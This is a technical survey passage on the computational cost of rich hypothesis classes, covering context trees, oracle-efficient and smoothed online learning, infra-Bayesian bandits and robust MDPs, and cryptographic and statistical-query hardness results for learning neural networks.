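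Veness and colleagues say that the agent will do poorly if no context tree of limited depth predicts the environment well, and that it will need an impractical amount of experience if only a large tree can do so. They thought it unrealistic to expect the agent to handle real images or sound. A context tree can be enormous even for a simple rule, such as copying the bit from thirty rounds ago. The same is true of the automata of regular decision processes.

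Context trees therefore satisfy Kosoy's preference for simple hypotheses but fall well short on richness. Planning is feasible when the agent knows the right tree, because an automaton with at most about L·D states can track the current context in a tree with L leaves. But the agent plans with the whole mixture, and computing the ideal balance between exploring and earning reward is then intractable, so Veness and colleagues made it occasionally take random actions instead. Password games rule out a good regret bound for this class too, since a tree of size proportional to n can describe a lock that opens when the last n actions spell a password.

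### A perfect optimiser is not enough

Most large classes have no recursion like the one for context trees, but there are often good methods for finding the predictor that best fits the data, which is what training a neural network attempts. If the examples are independent draws from a fixed distribution, a learner with a perfect optimiser needs only about log N examples and can then use the predictor it returns. Hazan and Koren (2015) proved in *The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning* that such an optimiser does not remove the computational burden of Hedge. Even if every call to the optimiser takes constant time, the total time needed for low average regret can be of order √N.

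Hazan and Koren divide N = n² predictors into n blocks of n and hide one good predictor in each block. In round t, the good predictors in block t and later blocks lose nothing, and all other predictors lose 1. The good predictor in the last block therefore never loses. But after t − 1 rounds, the optimiser can return the good predictor from block t − 1, which has lost nothing so far but will lose 1 in round t. To avoid that loss, the learner has to find a good predictor in a later block, and the optimiser's output gives no information about where one is. Hazan and Koren show that the learner must inspect at least n/4 predictors on average to keep its average regret below one half. For 2¹⁰⁰ predictors, n/4 is about 3 × 10¹⁴.

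They also give an algorithm that matches this bound up to logarithmic factors. It first picks about √N predictors at random. If all N predictors are ranked by the last round in which each had the best record so far, from latest to earliest, then with high probability the sample contains one of the top √N. The algorithm competes with this predictor until the predictor leads for the last time. After that, at most √N different predictors take the lead, and the algorithm only has to track those. This means tracking far fewer predictors than running Hedge on all N, but the number is still exponential in the length of a predictor's description.

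### Data that an opponent cannot aim

The hard example depends on an opponent who can make the optimiser's latest answer fail in the next round. Suppose there are only two predictors, one that always predicts 0 and one that always predicts 1, and the opponent makes each label the opposite of what the current leader predicts. A learner that follows the leader is then wrong every time, although one of the predictors is wrong at most half the time. James Hannan's 1957 remedy was to add random noise to the past losses before choosing the leader, so that the opponent cannot be sure which predictor the learner will follow.

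For large classes, noise can overcome Hazan and Koren's bound if the opponent has limited control over the inputs, but noise alone does not. Inputs are σ-smooth if, whatever has happened so far, the probability that the next input falls in any given set is at most 1/σ times that set's probability under some fixed base distribution. With σ = 1, the inputs are independent draws from the base distribution, and smaller values give the opponent more freedom.

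For example, suppose each predictor labels a number between 0 and 1 according to whether it exceeds some threshold. An unrestricted opponent can keep choosing a number between two thresholds that still fit the data and giving it the label the learner didn't predict, so the learner can be wrong forever. Now suppose the base distribution is uniform and σ = 0.1. Once all the thresholds that still fit the data lie within an interval of length 0.001, the next input falls in that interval with probability at most 1%.

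Nika Haghtalab, Adam Block and their colleagues developed much of the theory of smoothed online learning. *Oracle-Efficient Online Learning for Beyond Worst-Case Adversaries* (2022) proves that, given an optimiser, online learning from smoothed data is as computationally efficient as learning from a fixed dataset. Most of these methods need to draw samples from the base distribution, which a real-world learner would not know. Block and colleagues removed this requirement in 2024 when some predictor in the class explains the labels, and Moïse Blanchard removed it for arbitrary labels in 2025, though without an efficient algorithm.

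Voitovych, Block and colleagues (2026), in *Oracle-Efficient and Parameter-Free Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning*, supplied one. In each round, their learner draws a fresh Gaussian number G_s for every past example and calls the optimiser once to find the predictor f that minimises

Σ [ ℓ(f(x_s), y_s) + G_s·f(x_s) ],

where the sum runs over past inputs x_s with labels y_s. For predictors that answer +1 or −1, its regret is at most d·√(T/σ), up to logarithmic factors. Here d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. The learner does not need to know the base distribution, σ or T, and its bound is within a factor of √d of the best possible.

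Buzaglo and Hazan (2026), in *Oracle-Efficient Online Classification with Stochastic Inputs and Adversarial Outputs*, obtain a sharper bound when inputs are drawn independently from an unknown distribution, even if the opponent chooses the losses after seeing each input. An algorithm of almost the same form achieves Hedge's regret of √(T log N), up to factors of log T, with at most one call to the optimiser per round. They also show that if the learner sees only the loss of the action it took, as an agent would, its regret grows like T^(2/3).

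These guarantees are incomplete for agents because they compare predictors only on the inputs that actually occurred, and don't account for any better situations that different actions would have led to. Smoothness also excludes most deterministic worlds. If the past fully determines the next input, the base distribution must give that input a probability of at least σ, so with σ = 0.01 the world can produce at most 100 different inputs.

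Assuming a fast optimiser is a large assumption too. A fast optimiser for the class of all short, fast programs would break ciphers, just as exact inference would. So the existence of an algorithm that is efficient when given an optimiser does not show that a class is feasible to learn.

### Structure in place of an optimiser

A learner can also avoid Hazan and Koren's bound by using more of a problem's structure. Their learner can look up losses and call the optimiser, but it has no information about how the losses of different predictors are related. In the example with 100 forks, each road's delay affects 2⁹⁹ routes, and the driver can use this to find the best route by choosing the faster road at each fork.

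*Oracle-efficient Hybrid Learning with Constrained Adversaries* (Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim, 2026) uses a weaker kind of structure in two-player games where one player's gain is the other's loss. Hazan and Koren had shown that approximately solving such games can also take time of order √N, even if each player can instantly compute a best response to the other. Okoroafor and colleagues give an algorithm that is efficient even when the players have enormous sets of strategies, provided the payoff depends on each player's strategy only through a single number for each random input, and in a suitably convex way.

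Context tree weighting needs no optimiser, because its trees consist of parts that the learner can sum over separately. Veness and colleagues point out that the recursion still works if the trees branch on the answers to any fixed list of D yes-or-no questions about the history instead of on the last D bits. The rule that copies the bit from thirty rounds ago then needs only two leaves, if the designer puts the right question first. Willems, Shtarkov and Tjalkens also described three much larger classes of trees in 1996, but predicting with those takes time exponential in D. This approach makes a rich prior computationally feasible only if its hypotheses have parts that can be summed over separately, and making the class more expressive can easily destroy that property.

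## Infra-Bayesian bandits and robust decision-making

To find the action with the best worst case, an infra-Bayesian agent has to solve a minimisation inside a maximisation. How much computation this adds depends on the shape of the credal sets and on how the agent's choices affect them.

### A single decision

Suppose the farmer choosing between rice and wheat can divide the field, planting a share q with rice. The expected reward is 5.4 − 2.4q if the chance of a wet season is 30% and 4.4 + 3.6q if it is 80%. The best guarantee is the largest v for which

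v ≤ 5.4 − 2.4q, v ≤ 4.4 + 3.6q and 0 ≤ q ≤ 1.

This problem is a linear programme, meaning it maximises a linear quantity under linear constraints, so a computer can solve it in polynomial time. The solution is q = 1/6, which guarantees 5.0, while wheat alone guarantees 4.4.

The same method works for any credal set that is a polytope (a shape with flat sides), with one constraint per corner. But a polytope can have a huge number of corners. If the farmer has a hundred fields, each with its own chance of rain between 30% and 80%, then 200 inequalities describe the possibilities, but there are 2¹⁰⁰ corners. Duality avoids having to list them. If the credal set consists of all μ with Aμ ≥ c, and the expected reward is g·μ, then

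min { g·μ : Aμ ≥ c } = max { c·z : Aᵀz = g, z ≥ 0 }.

The inner minimum is now a maximum. If g depends linearly on the agent's choice, the agent can optimise its choice and z together in one linear programme with one extra variable per inequality, so the worst-case rule adds little computation.

### Planning over many steps

A robust MDP is an MDP in which each state and action comes with a set of possible distributions for the next state. It is rectangular if nature can choose from each of these sets independently. Garud Iyengar, and separately Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, showed in 2005 that backward induction still works for rectangular robust MDPs. The update becomes

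W_{k+1}(s) = max over a of min over P in 𝒫(s,a) of [ r(s,a) + Σ P(s′) · W_k(s′) ],

where 𝒫(s,a) is the set for state s and action a. If these sets are polytopes, each inner minimum is a small linear programme, so planning takes polynomial time.

The machine earns 1 per round when working and 0.4 when worn. Suppose its chance of wearing out can be anything from 0.4 to 0.8 and can change from round to round. With two rounds left, a working machine guarantees an expected total of 1 + 0.8 · 0.4 + 0.2 · 1 = 1.52, compared with 1.7 when the chance was exactly one half. In the long run, the owner can guarantee an average of 5/9 per round by repairing the machine whenever it is worn. This two-state model can accurately describe a machine with thousands of interacting parts, as long as the chance of wear stays within the range, whereas an ordinary MDP would need states for all the parts.

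Planning becomes hard when the same unknown quantity affects several states. Wolfram Wiesemann, Daniel Kuhn and Berç Rustem proved in 2013 that planning in robust MDPs is NP-hard in general. In a reduction from 3-SAT, the environment picks one of a formula's m clauses at random and checks its three parts in turn. An unknown number pᵢ is the probability that a check finds variable i true, and it is the same in every clause. The agent has no choices, and gets a reward of 1 if all three parts turn out false. If an assignment satisfies the formula, the pᵢ can be set to match it, so the guaranteed reward is 0. If no assignment does, the guaranteed reward is at least 1/m. Computing the guarantee of even a fixed policy would therefore reveal whether the formula is satisfiable.

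A planner could let the pᵢ vary independently across states. This makes the problem rectangular and easy to solve, and the resulting guarantee is still valid because the change only enlarges the credal set. But nature could then make each clause true separately, so the guarantee would be 0 for every formula.

Environments that respond to the agent's policy require even more computation. In an ordinary MDP, the agent can choose its action in each state separately, because what it would do in states it never reaches makes no difference. Suppose instead that an agent will face one of n yes-or-no questions, each corresponding to a variable in a logical formula, but a predictor first reads its whole policy. The predictor picks a random clause of the formula and gives a reward of 1 if the agent's answers to the clause's three questions would make it true. The best policy is the assignment that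 satisfies the most clauses, and finding it is NP-hard even though the agent acts only once and has only two actions.

### Learning which constraints hold

So far, the agent has known the credal sets. In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy (2025) studies an agent that has to learn them. In each round the agent picks an arm, nature picks a distribution from that arm's credal set, and the agent sees an outcome that determines its reward. The map from arms to credal sets is fixed but unknown. For example, a hypothesis might specify how the amount of fertiliser affects the expected total harvest of beans and maize, but not how the total divides between them. The agent can learn how fertiliser affects the expected total even if nature keeps changing the division.

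In the linear version, each hypothesis is a point in a Z-dimensional space and imposes W linear constraints on the outcome probabilities. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, give Kosoy's regret bound as

Z² · (1/sine + 1) · R · √(W·T),

up to constants and logarithmic factors. R is a kind of condition number, which measures how much small errors grow when one solves the constraints. "Sine" refers to the angle at which the constraints meet the boundary of the set of possible distributions. A small angle makes learning harder because a tiny error in a constraint can greatly change what it allows. For example, a line 0.999 from the centre of a unit circle has a segment about 0.09 long inside the circle, and at 0.99 the segment is about 0.28 long.

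The bound does not depend on the number of arms or outcomes. But it concerns only the amount of data, not how long the agent needs to compute its next choice.

Kosoy and Pathak found a special case with a feasible algorithm. The arms x form a ball, as do the possible outcomes y, the reward is linear, and each hypothesis requires the expected outcome to satisfy

Cy + Bx + d = 0

for some unknown C, B and d. They also require the angle between the constraints and the boundary of the outcome ball to stay above a fixed minimum.

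The learner never estimates C, B and d directly. It keeps a record of which combinations of arm and average outcome it has seen, in the form of an ellipsoid that grows with experience. To choose an arm, it computes the score

U(x) = min over y of [ r(x,y) + λ·p(x,y) ],

where p is small for combinations that resemble the record and large for unfamiliar ones. The penalty makes it expensive for nature to respond with an unfamiliar bad outcome, so arms the learner knows little about get optimistic scores. The learner plays the arm with the highest score until n·p(x,ȳ) reaches 1, where ȳ is the average of the n outcomes since it chose the arm. It then adds this average to the ellipsoid and chooses again.

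Each addition at least doubles a determinant that measures the ellipsoid's size, which can happen only about log T times for a fixed number of dimensions. With ten-dimensional arms and outcomes, the learner chooses an arm at most about 360 times in a million rounds. Each choice adds at most about λ to the regret, and each round adds about 1/λ, so setting λ = √T gives a total regret of about √T. Kosoy and Pathak first proved a bound of order T^(2/3), which GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, then improved to √T.

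Choosing the arm with the highest score requires solving a max–min problem. Duality turns this problem into a single maximisation with six quadratic constraints. Daniel Bienstock's 2016 algorithm solves such problems approximately in polynomial time when the number of constraints is fixed.

### Small changes that make it intractable

In this setting, the choice of arm shifts the set of possible outcomes, which makes the guaranteed reward a convex function of the arm. On a polytope, a convex function reaches its maximum at a corner. If the arms form a simplex, the higher-dimensional version of a triangle, there are few corners, and a standard bandit algorithm can treat each one as a separate arm. A cube in n dimensions has 2ⁿ corners, so the same approach would require 2ⁿ separate arms.

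Kosoy and Pathak use the cube to encode the problem of dividing a graph's vertices into two groups with as many edges as possible between them. An arm assigns each vertex i a number xᵢ between −1 and 1, and the guaranteed reward increases with the sum of (xᵢ − xⱼ)² over all edges. At a corner, every edge between the groups contributes 4 and every other edge contributes 0. Finding the best arm therefore solves the graph problem, which is NP-hard.

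Planning is also NP-hard if the outcomes form a simplex, even when the arms form a ball. This is a serious limitation, because the probabilities of a finite list of outcomes always form a simplex. A third change, letting the matrix C depend on the arm, makes planning NP-hard too. Since a good learner can serve as a planner here, efficient learning is impossible in all three cases unless randomised polynomial-time algorithms can solve every problem in NP.

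In one example, planning is easy but learning is hard. Each round, the agent proposes k vertices, and the outcome is a graph. The agent's reward is the fraction of pairs among its k vertices that are connected in the graph. The hidden hypothesis is a set U of k vertices that form a clique in every graph, meaning that they are all connected to each other. Other pairs may or may not be connected. An agent that knows U can propose it and earn 1 every round. But nature can show the same graph every round, and a learner with low regret then has to find a clique of size k in it, which is NP-hard. More data would not help, because the learner sees the whole graph after one round.

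### Decision-estimation coefficients

*The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (2021) introduced the decision-estimation coefficient, a more general measure of how much data a decision problem needs. It depends on whether an agent can always either do well or learn something. Appel and Kosoy extend the coefficient to credal sets.

Suppose the agent's current estimate is M̄, while the true hypothesis may be any M in the class. They define

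dec_γ(M̄) = min over p of max over M of { V_M − E[f(a)] − γ·E[D²(M̄(a) → M(a))] }.

Here p is the distribution from which the agent draws its action a, V_M is the highest reward the agent can guarantee under M, and f(a) is the worst-case reward for a under M̄. D measures how far M̄'s predictions are from being compatible with M, and γ is how much regret the agent will accept in exchange for information. The coefficient is small if the agent can choose p so that, whenever the worst-case reward under its estimate is much lower than V_M, its observations tend to reveal the error.

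The distance D(Ψ → Φ) is asymmetric. It is the largest Hellinger distance from any distribution in Ψ to the nearest one in Φ. Hellinger distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. An estimate of exactly a 50% chance of rain is at distance zero from the hypothesis that the chance is between 30% and 80%, because observations that fit the estimate cannot refute the hypothesis.

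The main theorem uses a version with a fixed error budget ε,

dec_ε(M̄) = min over γ > 0 of [ max(dec_γ(M̄), 0) + γ·ε² ],

and takes its largest value over all M̄, written dec_ε. With ε = √(β/T), regret is at most

2T · dec_ε + α + 2Tδ.

With probability at least 1 − δ, β bounds the estimates' total squared error and α bounds their total overestimate of the reward. A robust learner has to control both. Suppose a true hypothesis is that an arm's reward is at least 0.7, the actual reward is 0.8, and the learner keeps predicting 0.9. The prediction is compatible with the hypothesis, so its measured error is zero, but it overestimates the reward by 0.1 every time.

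Appel and Kosoy produce the estimates with a simulated prediction market, an idea partly inspired by Garrabrant induction. Each hypothesis is a bettor that profits when the market's predictions are incompatible with it, and one more bettor profits when the market is too optimistic. The algorithm sets the odds so that total wealth never changes, which limits how often any bettor can win. For a finite class of N hypotheses, β is at most ln(2N/δ), and α grows only like √T.

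With 2¹⁰⁰ hypotheses and δ = 0.001, β is only about 77, so the algorithm needs a modest amount of data. But, like exponential weights, it would take impossibly long to run, because it has to track 2¹⁰⁰ bettors.

The coefficient also separates learnable classes from unlearnable ones. If dec_ε shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε and good enough estimates exist, regret can grow like T^p with p below 1. If dec_ε shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, no algorithm achieves such a rate. The upper and lower bounds on regret do not always match. When dec_ε shrinks like √ε, the upper bound grows like T^(3/4) and the lower bound like √T, ignoring what estimation adds to the regret.

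### Unknown Markov games

A robust MDP is equivalent to a two-player game in which the agent picks actions and an opponent picks from the sets of possible distributions. Yi Tian, Yuanhao Wang and colleagues studied such games in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* (2020) to understand learning against other players. A discussion of Kosoy's bandit work, *linear infra bayesian bandits*, points out that their result is technically a robust regret bound, although they did not present it as one.

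Their guarantee compares the learner's reward with the value it could secure against the worst opponent. They also proved that competing with the best policy in hindsight can take a number of episodes exponential in the episode length H. For example, an opponent can give reward only when the learner plays a secret sequence of H actions, which is the same in every episode. The opponent could also have withheld all reward, so the guaranteed value is 0 and a learner that never finds the sequence has no regret by the worst-case standard.

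For S states, A actions and T episodes, Appel and Kosoy improve the bound's growth in T from T^(2/3) to √T, but their bound grows faster with S. After adjusting for the different reward scales and ignoring constants and logarithms, their bound is smaller than the earlier one only after about S⁷·A episodes, which is a hundred million for ten states and ten actions. Their algorithm is also not computationally efficient.

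| Setting | Regret, up to constants and logarithms | Feasible algorithm? |
|---|---|---|
| Linear bandits, Kosoy | Z²(1/sine + 1)R√(WT) | No, data only |
| Linear bandits, Appel and Kosoy | Z(1/sine + 1)R√(WT) | No, data only |
| Linear bandits with balls, Kosoy and Pathak | √T times a polynomial in the problem's size | Yes |
| Robust MDPs, Tian and colleagues | H²(SAT²)^(1/3) | Yes |
| Robust MDPs, Appel and Kosoy | H√(S³AT) | No, data only |

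It is an open question whether a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve √T regret in robust MDPs. Appel and Kosoy cite such an algorithm for games in which the learner sees its opponent's actions, but in a robust MDP the learner usually doesn't see which distribution nature chose.

### A working agent

Aryal and colleagues built an infra-Bayesian agent for problems in which each round is a separate decision. Each extreme point of its belief consists of a scaled probability distribution and an offset. When an observation rules out some possible histories, the offset keeps the reward expected from them, so that later choices stay consistent with the agent's original plan. Updates are linear and create no new extreme points. The agent chooses the policy with the best worst case from a fixed list of candidates, which can include randomised policies.

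With a single extreme point, the agent behaved exactly like a Bayesian one on ordinary two-armed bandits. In a second test, the first arm's chance of paying out could vary unpredictably between 30% and 70%, and the second arm's between 40% and 80%. The agent always pulled the second arm, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4 per round. Bayesian agents that were certain each arm's chance was at a particular end of its range could do worse, although one with a uniform prior would also have pulled the second arm.

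The most informative test involved a possible trap. One arm gave a reward 70% of the time and the other 30%, and the agents had to learn which was which. In risky worlds, the 70% arm also had a small chance of causing a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to the world being risky and planned for the worst case.

| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
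|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

The infra-Bayesian agent therefore did much better than a Bayesian agent with a badly wrong prior and no better than one with the right prior. In mostly safe worlds, its caution led to nearly a hundred times the Bayesian agent's regret.

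The agent also played Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts 10 in a closed box only if it predicts that the agent will take only that box. A second box contains 1. The agent knew the rules and the predictor's accuracy. It correctly took only the closed box when the accuracy was above 55%, and both boxes when it was below.

Aryal and colleagues report no running times, and they describe scaling to large hypothesis classes as an open problem. Their representation could make scaling difficult in two ways. First, a weighted mixture of k credal sets with two extreme points each can have up to 2^k extreme points, although storing the sets separately and adding their minima would avoid listing them. The second and harder problem is the number of policies. If probabilities vary in steps of 0.1, a single decision has 11 possible policies with two actions and 92,378 with ten.

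### How much the guarantees are worth

*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* concludes that the general guarantees so far are "pretty weak", though the theory may be getting closer to the problem. It also gives an example of behavior that the guarantees should rule out. An agent's reward depends only on its action, and its hypotheses are all bandits, whose observations are independent from round to round. The agent could play the worse action for as long as its observations alternate between 0 and 1. Its regret would be tiny on every bandit, since none is likely to produce this pattern for long, but if the observations did keep alternating, it would play the worse action forever.

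An infra-Bayesian learner can rule this out with the hypothesis "anything may be observed", which guarantees the reward of the better action here because rewards do not depend on observations. In other problems the learner needs more specific hypotheses. As Appel and Kosoy note, a learner with low regret on the whole class earns at least roughly the best reward guaranteed by any of its true hypotheses. A richer class can therefore give stronger guarantees, but takes more computation to search.

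The bounds above also fail to favour simple hypotheses, which a frugal universal prior must do. Small rectangular robust MDPs allow feasible planning and, with resets, feasible learning. They are richer than ordinary small MDPs because an approximate table can still be true, but the table must still list every state the agent needs to distinguish.

*linear infra bayesian bandits* defends the bandit results as a test on a toy model, which showed that infra-Bayesian learning does not need an impossible amount of data. It leaves open whether linear models will have a role in the final theory. It also suggests that an efficient algorithm was missing probably just because nobody had got around to finding one. Kosoy and Pathak's algorithm supports this for balls, but their hardness results show that for many other shapes, including the simplex, the obstacle is computational.

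## Neural networks as a hypothesis class: hardness results

Neural networks already learn many real tasks, so the class of all small networks is an obvious candidate for a rich prior. A network computes its output in layers. Each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. A unit of this kind is a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. With one hidden layer, the network's output for an input x is

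f(x) = Σ a_j · max(0, w_j·x + b_j),

where the sum runs over the hidden units, and training adjusts the numbers a_j and b_j and the vectors w_j. Deeper networks pass the outputs of one layer on to the next. A deep enough network can imitate any circuit without being much larger, so networks of polynomial size can represent about as much as fast programs can. A computer can also evaluate them quickly. Whether a fast algorithm can learn them from examples is a separate question.

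### PAC learning

Leslie Valiant's 1984 definition of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning makes this question precise. The learner receives examples (x, f(x)), with inputs drawn independently from some distribution and f an unknown member of a known class. With probability at least 1 − δ, it must output a hypothesis that disagrees with f on at most a fraction ε of new inputs from the same distribution. For networks with numerical outputs, mean squared error replaces the fraction of disagreements. In Valiant's original version, the learner must succeed for every input distribution.

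This is easier than an agent's task, because the learner's choices don't affect what it sees next. A class that is hard to learn in this setting is therefore also hard for an agent to learn.

The amount of data is not the obstacle. As Servedio (2025) explains in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, if a class has N members, a learner needs only

(ln N + ln(1/δ)) / ε

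examples, and can then output any member that fits them all. A network with 10,000 weights of 16 bits each is one of 2^160,000 possibilities, so about 11 million examples are enough for an error of 1%. But the learner still has to find a network that fits. If P = NP, a fast method for this would exist, so a proof that no fast algorithm of any kind can learn the class has to assume at least that P ≠ NP.

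Some hardness results apply only to proper learners, which must output a member of the class being learned. For example, the class may contain formulas that join three "and" terms with "or". Finding one that fits the data is as hard as colouring a graph with three colours so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour, which is NP-complete. But a fast learner exists if it may instead output an "and" of short "or" clauses. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest's hardness theorem for tiny networks is also about fitting data with a particular representation, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against reading it as proof that small networks are impossible to train in practice. An agent only needs good predictions, so the results below concern improper learners, which may output any fast program.

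Even these results are worst-case. If a class is hard to learn, every fast algorithm fails on some of its functions, but the functions behind natural data may all be easy to learn.

### Learning to decrypt

Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant showed how to turn a public-key cipher into a class that is hard to learn. In one version of the RSA cipher, the public key is a product N = pq of two large primes, and a message x is encrypted as y = x³ mod N, the remainder when x³ is divided by N. Anyone who knows p and q can compute a number d such that x = y^d mod N. For example, p = 5 and q = 11 give N = 55 and d = 27. The message 2 is encrypted as 8, and 8²⁷ mod 55 is 2.

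An eavesdropper who knows only N can encrypt as many random messages as she likes. Each ciphertext, paired with its message, is a labelled example of the decryption function. A fast learner could turn these examples into a program that decrypts new messages, so no such learner exists if the cipher is secure.

Computing y^d directly seems to require a deep circuit, so this argument alone says little about simple classes. Kearns and Valiant therefore moved most of the work into the input. Each example now lists y, y², y⁴, y⁸ and so on, all mod N. The eavesdropper can compute these powers herself, so they do not help her. But decryption now only has to multiply the right ones together, which for d = 27 are y, y², y⁸ and y¹⁶. Boolean formulas of polynomial size can do this, so they are hard to learn as well. Kearns and Valiant proved the same for finite automata of polynomial size and for circuits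 with a fixed number of layers of majority gates, which are a simple kind of neural network. (The result for automata assumes random examples. A learner that can also ask questions about the automaton has a much easier task.)

Adam Klivans and Alexander Sherstov used lattice-based ciphers to show that intersections of n^c halfspaces, for any fixed c > 0, are hard to learn on strings of n bits. A halfspace is the set of points on one side of a plane. A network with a single hidden layer can represent such an intersection with one hidden unit per halfspace and an output of 1 if the input lies in all of them, so the hardness result also applies to these networks.

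These theorems allow peculiar input distributions, such as lists of powers mod N, so learning might still be easy when the inputs are simple. Theorists usually test this with Gaussian inputs, whose coordinates are independent draws from a bell curve. In 2021, Amit Daniely and Gal Vardi transferred hardness from bits to Gaussian inputs. They replace each bit with a random Gaussian number that is positive if the bit is 1 and negative if it is 0. A network can recover the bits with a steep ramp function, which fails only for numbers very close to zero. When that happens, an extra term forces the output to zero, so the correct label is zero whatever the hidden function is. The conversion adds two hidden layers, and they used it to prove hardness for networks with three.

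### From lattices to one hidden layer

The reduction for one hidden layer starts with a lattice, the set of all whole-number combinations of d given vectors, which looks like a skewed grid. GapSVP is the problem of deciding whether the shortest nonzero vector in a lattice is shorter than some length t or longer than a given multiple of t. The hardness result assumes that no quantum computer can solve GapSVP in polynomial time when this multiple is polynomial in d. The LLL algorithm, which Arjen Lenstra, Hendrik Lenstra and László Lovász published in 1982, runs in polynomial time but solves GapSVP only when the multiple is exponential in d.

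In 2021, Joan Bruna and colleagues connected GapSVP to a statistical problem. Each example consists of a Gaussian input x in d dimensions and a number z between 0 and 1. Either z is random, or

z = γ·(w·x) + ξ mod 1,

where "mod 1" keeps only the fractional part, w is a hidden direction, γ is at least 2√d, and ξ is a little noise. A fast algorithm that can tell these two cases apart would give a fast quantum algorithm for GapSVP.

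Li, Zadik and Zampetakis (2024), in *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, show that a fast learner for such networks could tell them apart as follows:

1. Let φ be a zigzag function that goes from −1/4 to 1/4 and back over every interval of length 1. Replace each z with φ(z). Since φ repeats, dropping the whole-number part makes no difference, and in the second case the label becomes φ(γ·(w·x) + ξ).
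2. Add Gaussian noise much larger than ξ to every label. If ξ is typically a million times smaller than the added noise, a learner that sees 10,000 examples will notice its effect with probability at most about 0.4%. The labels now look like φ(γ·(w·x)) plus Gaussian noise.
3. The zigzag consists of straight pieces, so ReLUs can reproduce it exactly on a bounded interval. From −R to R, this takes 4R + 2 units. With d = 100 and γ = 20, γ·(w·x) lies between −120 and 120 for all but about two inputs in a billion, so 482 units are enough. The labels therefore look like the output of a small network plus noise.
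4. Run the learner, then test its hypothesis on new examples. If z was random, no hypothesis can predict the labels better than a constant. If z contained the hidden direction, the learner's hypothesis will.

If the assumption about GapSVP holds, no fast algorithm can do even slightly better than always guessing the average label. A successful learner would have to solve GapSVP for every lattice, so the conclusion holds even if only some lattices are hard.

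In the first step, *On the Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Single Periodic Neurons* (Song, Zadik and Bruna, 2021) proved hardness for a single unit with a periodic output, but only when an adversary chooses the small errors in the labels. The second step replaces these errors with Gaussian noise.

Without noise, the known proofs need two hidden layers. In *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, Chen, Gollakota and colleagues (2022) found a version of Daniely and Vardi's conversion that adds only one layer. They applied it to learning with rounding, the problem of recognising hidden linear equations modulo q from rounded results. If the resulting networks were learnable in polynomial time, this problem could be solved in quasi-polynomial time.

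When q is polynomial, the standard proof that learning with rounding is hard has to fix the number of examples before it sets the other parameters. *Information Loss Is All You Need* (Qian, 2026) removes this restriction for a related problem that rounds blocks of equations together. It shows that if standard lattice problems are hard for quantum computers, one fixed family of functions is hard to learn from any polynomial number of examples, even for quantum learners. Networks with two hidden layers can compute these functions. The inputs are uniform on a finite grid instead of Gaussian. The proof assistant Lean has verified the main theorems.

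| Result | Network | Inputs | Noise in labels | Assumed to be hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kearns and Valiant | Fixed number of layers of majority gates | Special | None | Breaking RSA and related problems |
| Klivans and Sherstov | One hidden layer | Arbitrary, on bits | None | Finding unique shortest lattice vectors |
| Daniely and Vardi | Three hidden layers | Gaussian | None | Breaking local pseudorandom generators |
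| Song, Zadik and Bruna | One periodic unit | Gaussian | Small, adversarial | GapSVP |
| Chen and colleagues | Two hidden layers | Gaussian | None | Learning with rounding |
| Li and colleagues | One hidden layer | Gaussian | Small, Gaussian | GapSVP |
| Qian | Two hidden layers | Uniform on a grid | None | GapSVP and a related lattice problem |

### Statistical queries and parity

A second line of work needs no cryptographic assumption, but it covers only learners that rely on averages. In Kearns's statistical query (SQ) model, the learner chooses a function q(x, y) of an input and its label, with values between −1 and 1, and receives the average of q to within some tolerance τ instead of seeing individual examples.

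Parity is the standard hard case. The inputs are n random bits, and the label is −1 if an odd number of the bits in some hidden set S are 1, and +1 otherwise. There are 2ⁿ possible sets. Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so their correlation, the average product of their labels, is zero. For example, the parities of {1} and {1, 2} agree exactly when the second bit is 0.

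The SQ dimension of a class is the largest number D such that the class contains D functions whose pairwise correlations are all at most 1/D in absolute value. The class of parities has SQ dimension 2ⁿ, the largest value possible.

To see why this makes learning hard, write a query as

q(x, y) = u(x) + y·g(x).

The average of u is the same for every parity, so only the second part can help the learner. Its average is the correlation c_S between g and the parity of S. Because the parities are uncorrelated with each other,

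Σ c_S² ≤ 1,

where the sum runs over all 2ⁿ sets. At most 1/τ² parities can therefore have a correlation with g larger than τ. For all the others, the average of u is an acceptable answer, and it gives the learner no information about which of them is the true one. With n = 100 and τ = 0.001, a query rules out at most a million of about 10³⁰ parities. Even a trillion queries would leave almost all of them.

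Gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, is subject to the same limit. Let h(x) be the network's output. For squared error, the gradient is, up to a constant factor,

E[h(x)·∇h(x)] − E[y·∇h(x)],

where ∇h(x) describes how the output changes with each weight. The labels affect only the second term, which consists of correlations between the hidden parity and functions the learner already knows. If no entry of ∇h(x) exceeds 1 and each gradient contains noise of about 0.001, then for almost every parity, the labels' contribution is lost in the noise. The network trains much as it would on coin flips.

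A network with n hidden units can compute any of these parities by applying a zigzag function to the number of ones in S, so the right weights exist but training fails to find them. Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* that the same limit holds for training on random minibatches, provided the gradients are not too precise and the batches are not too small.

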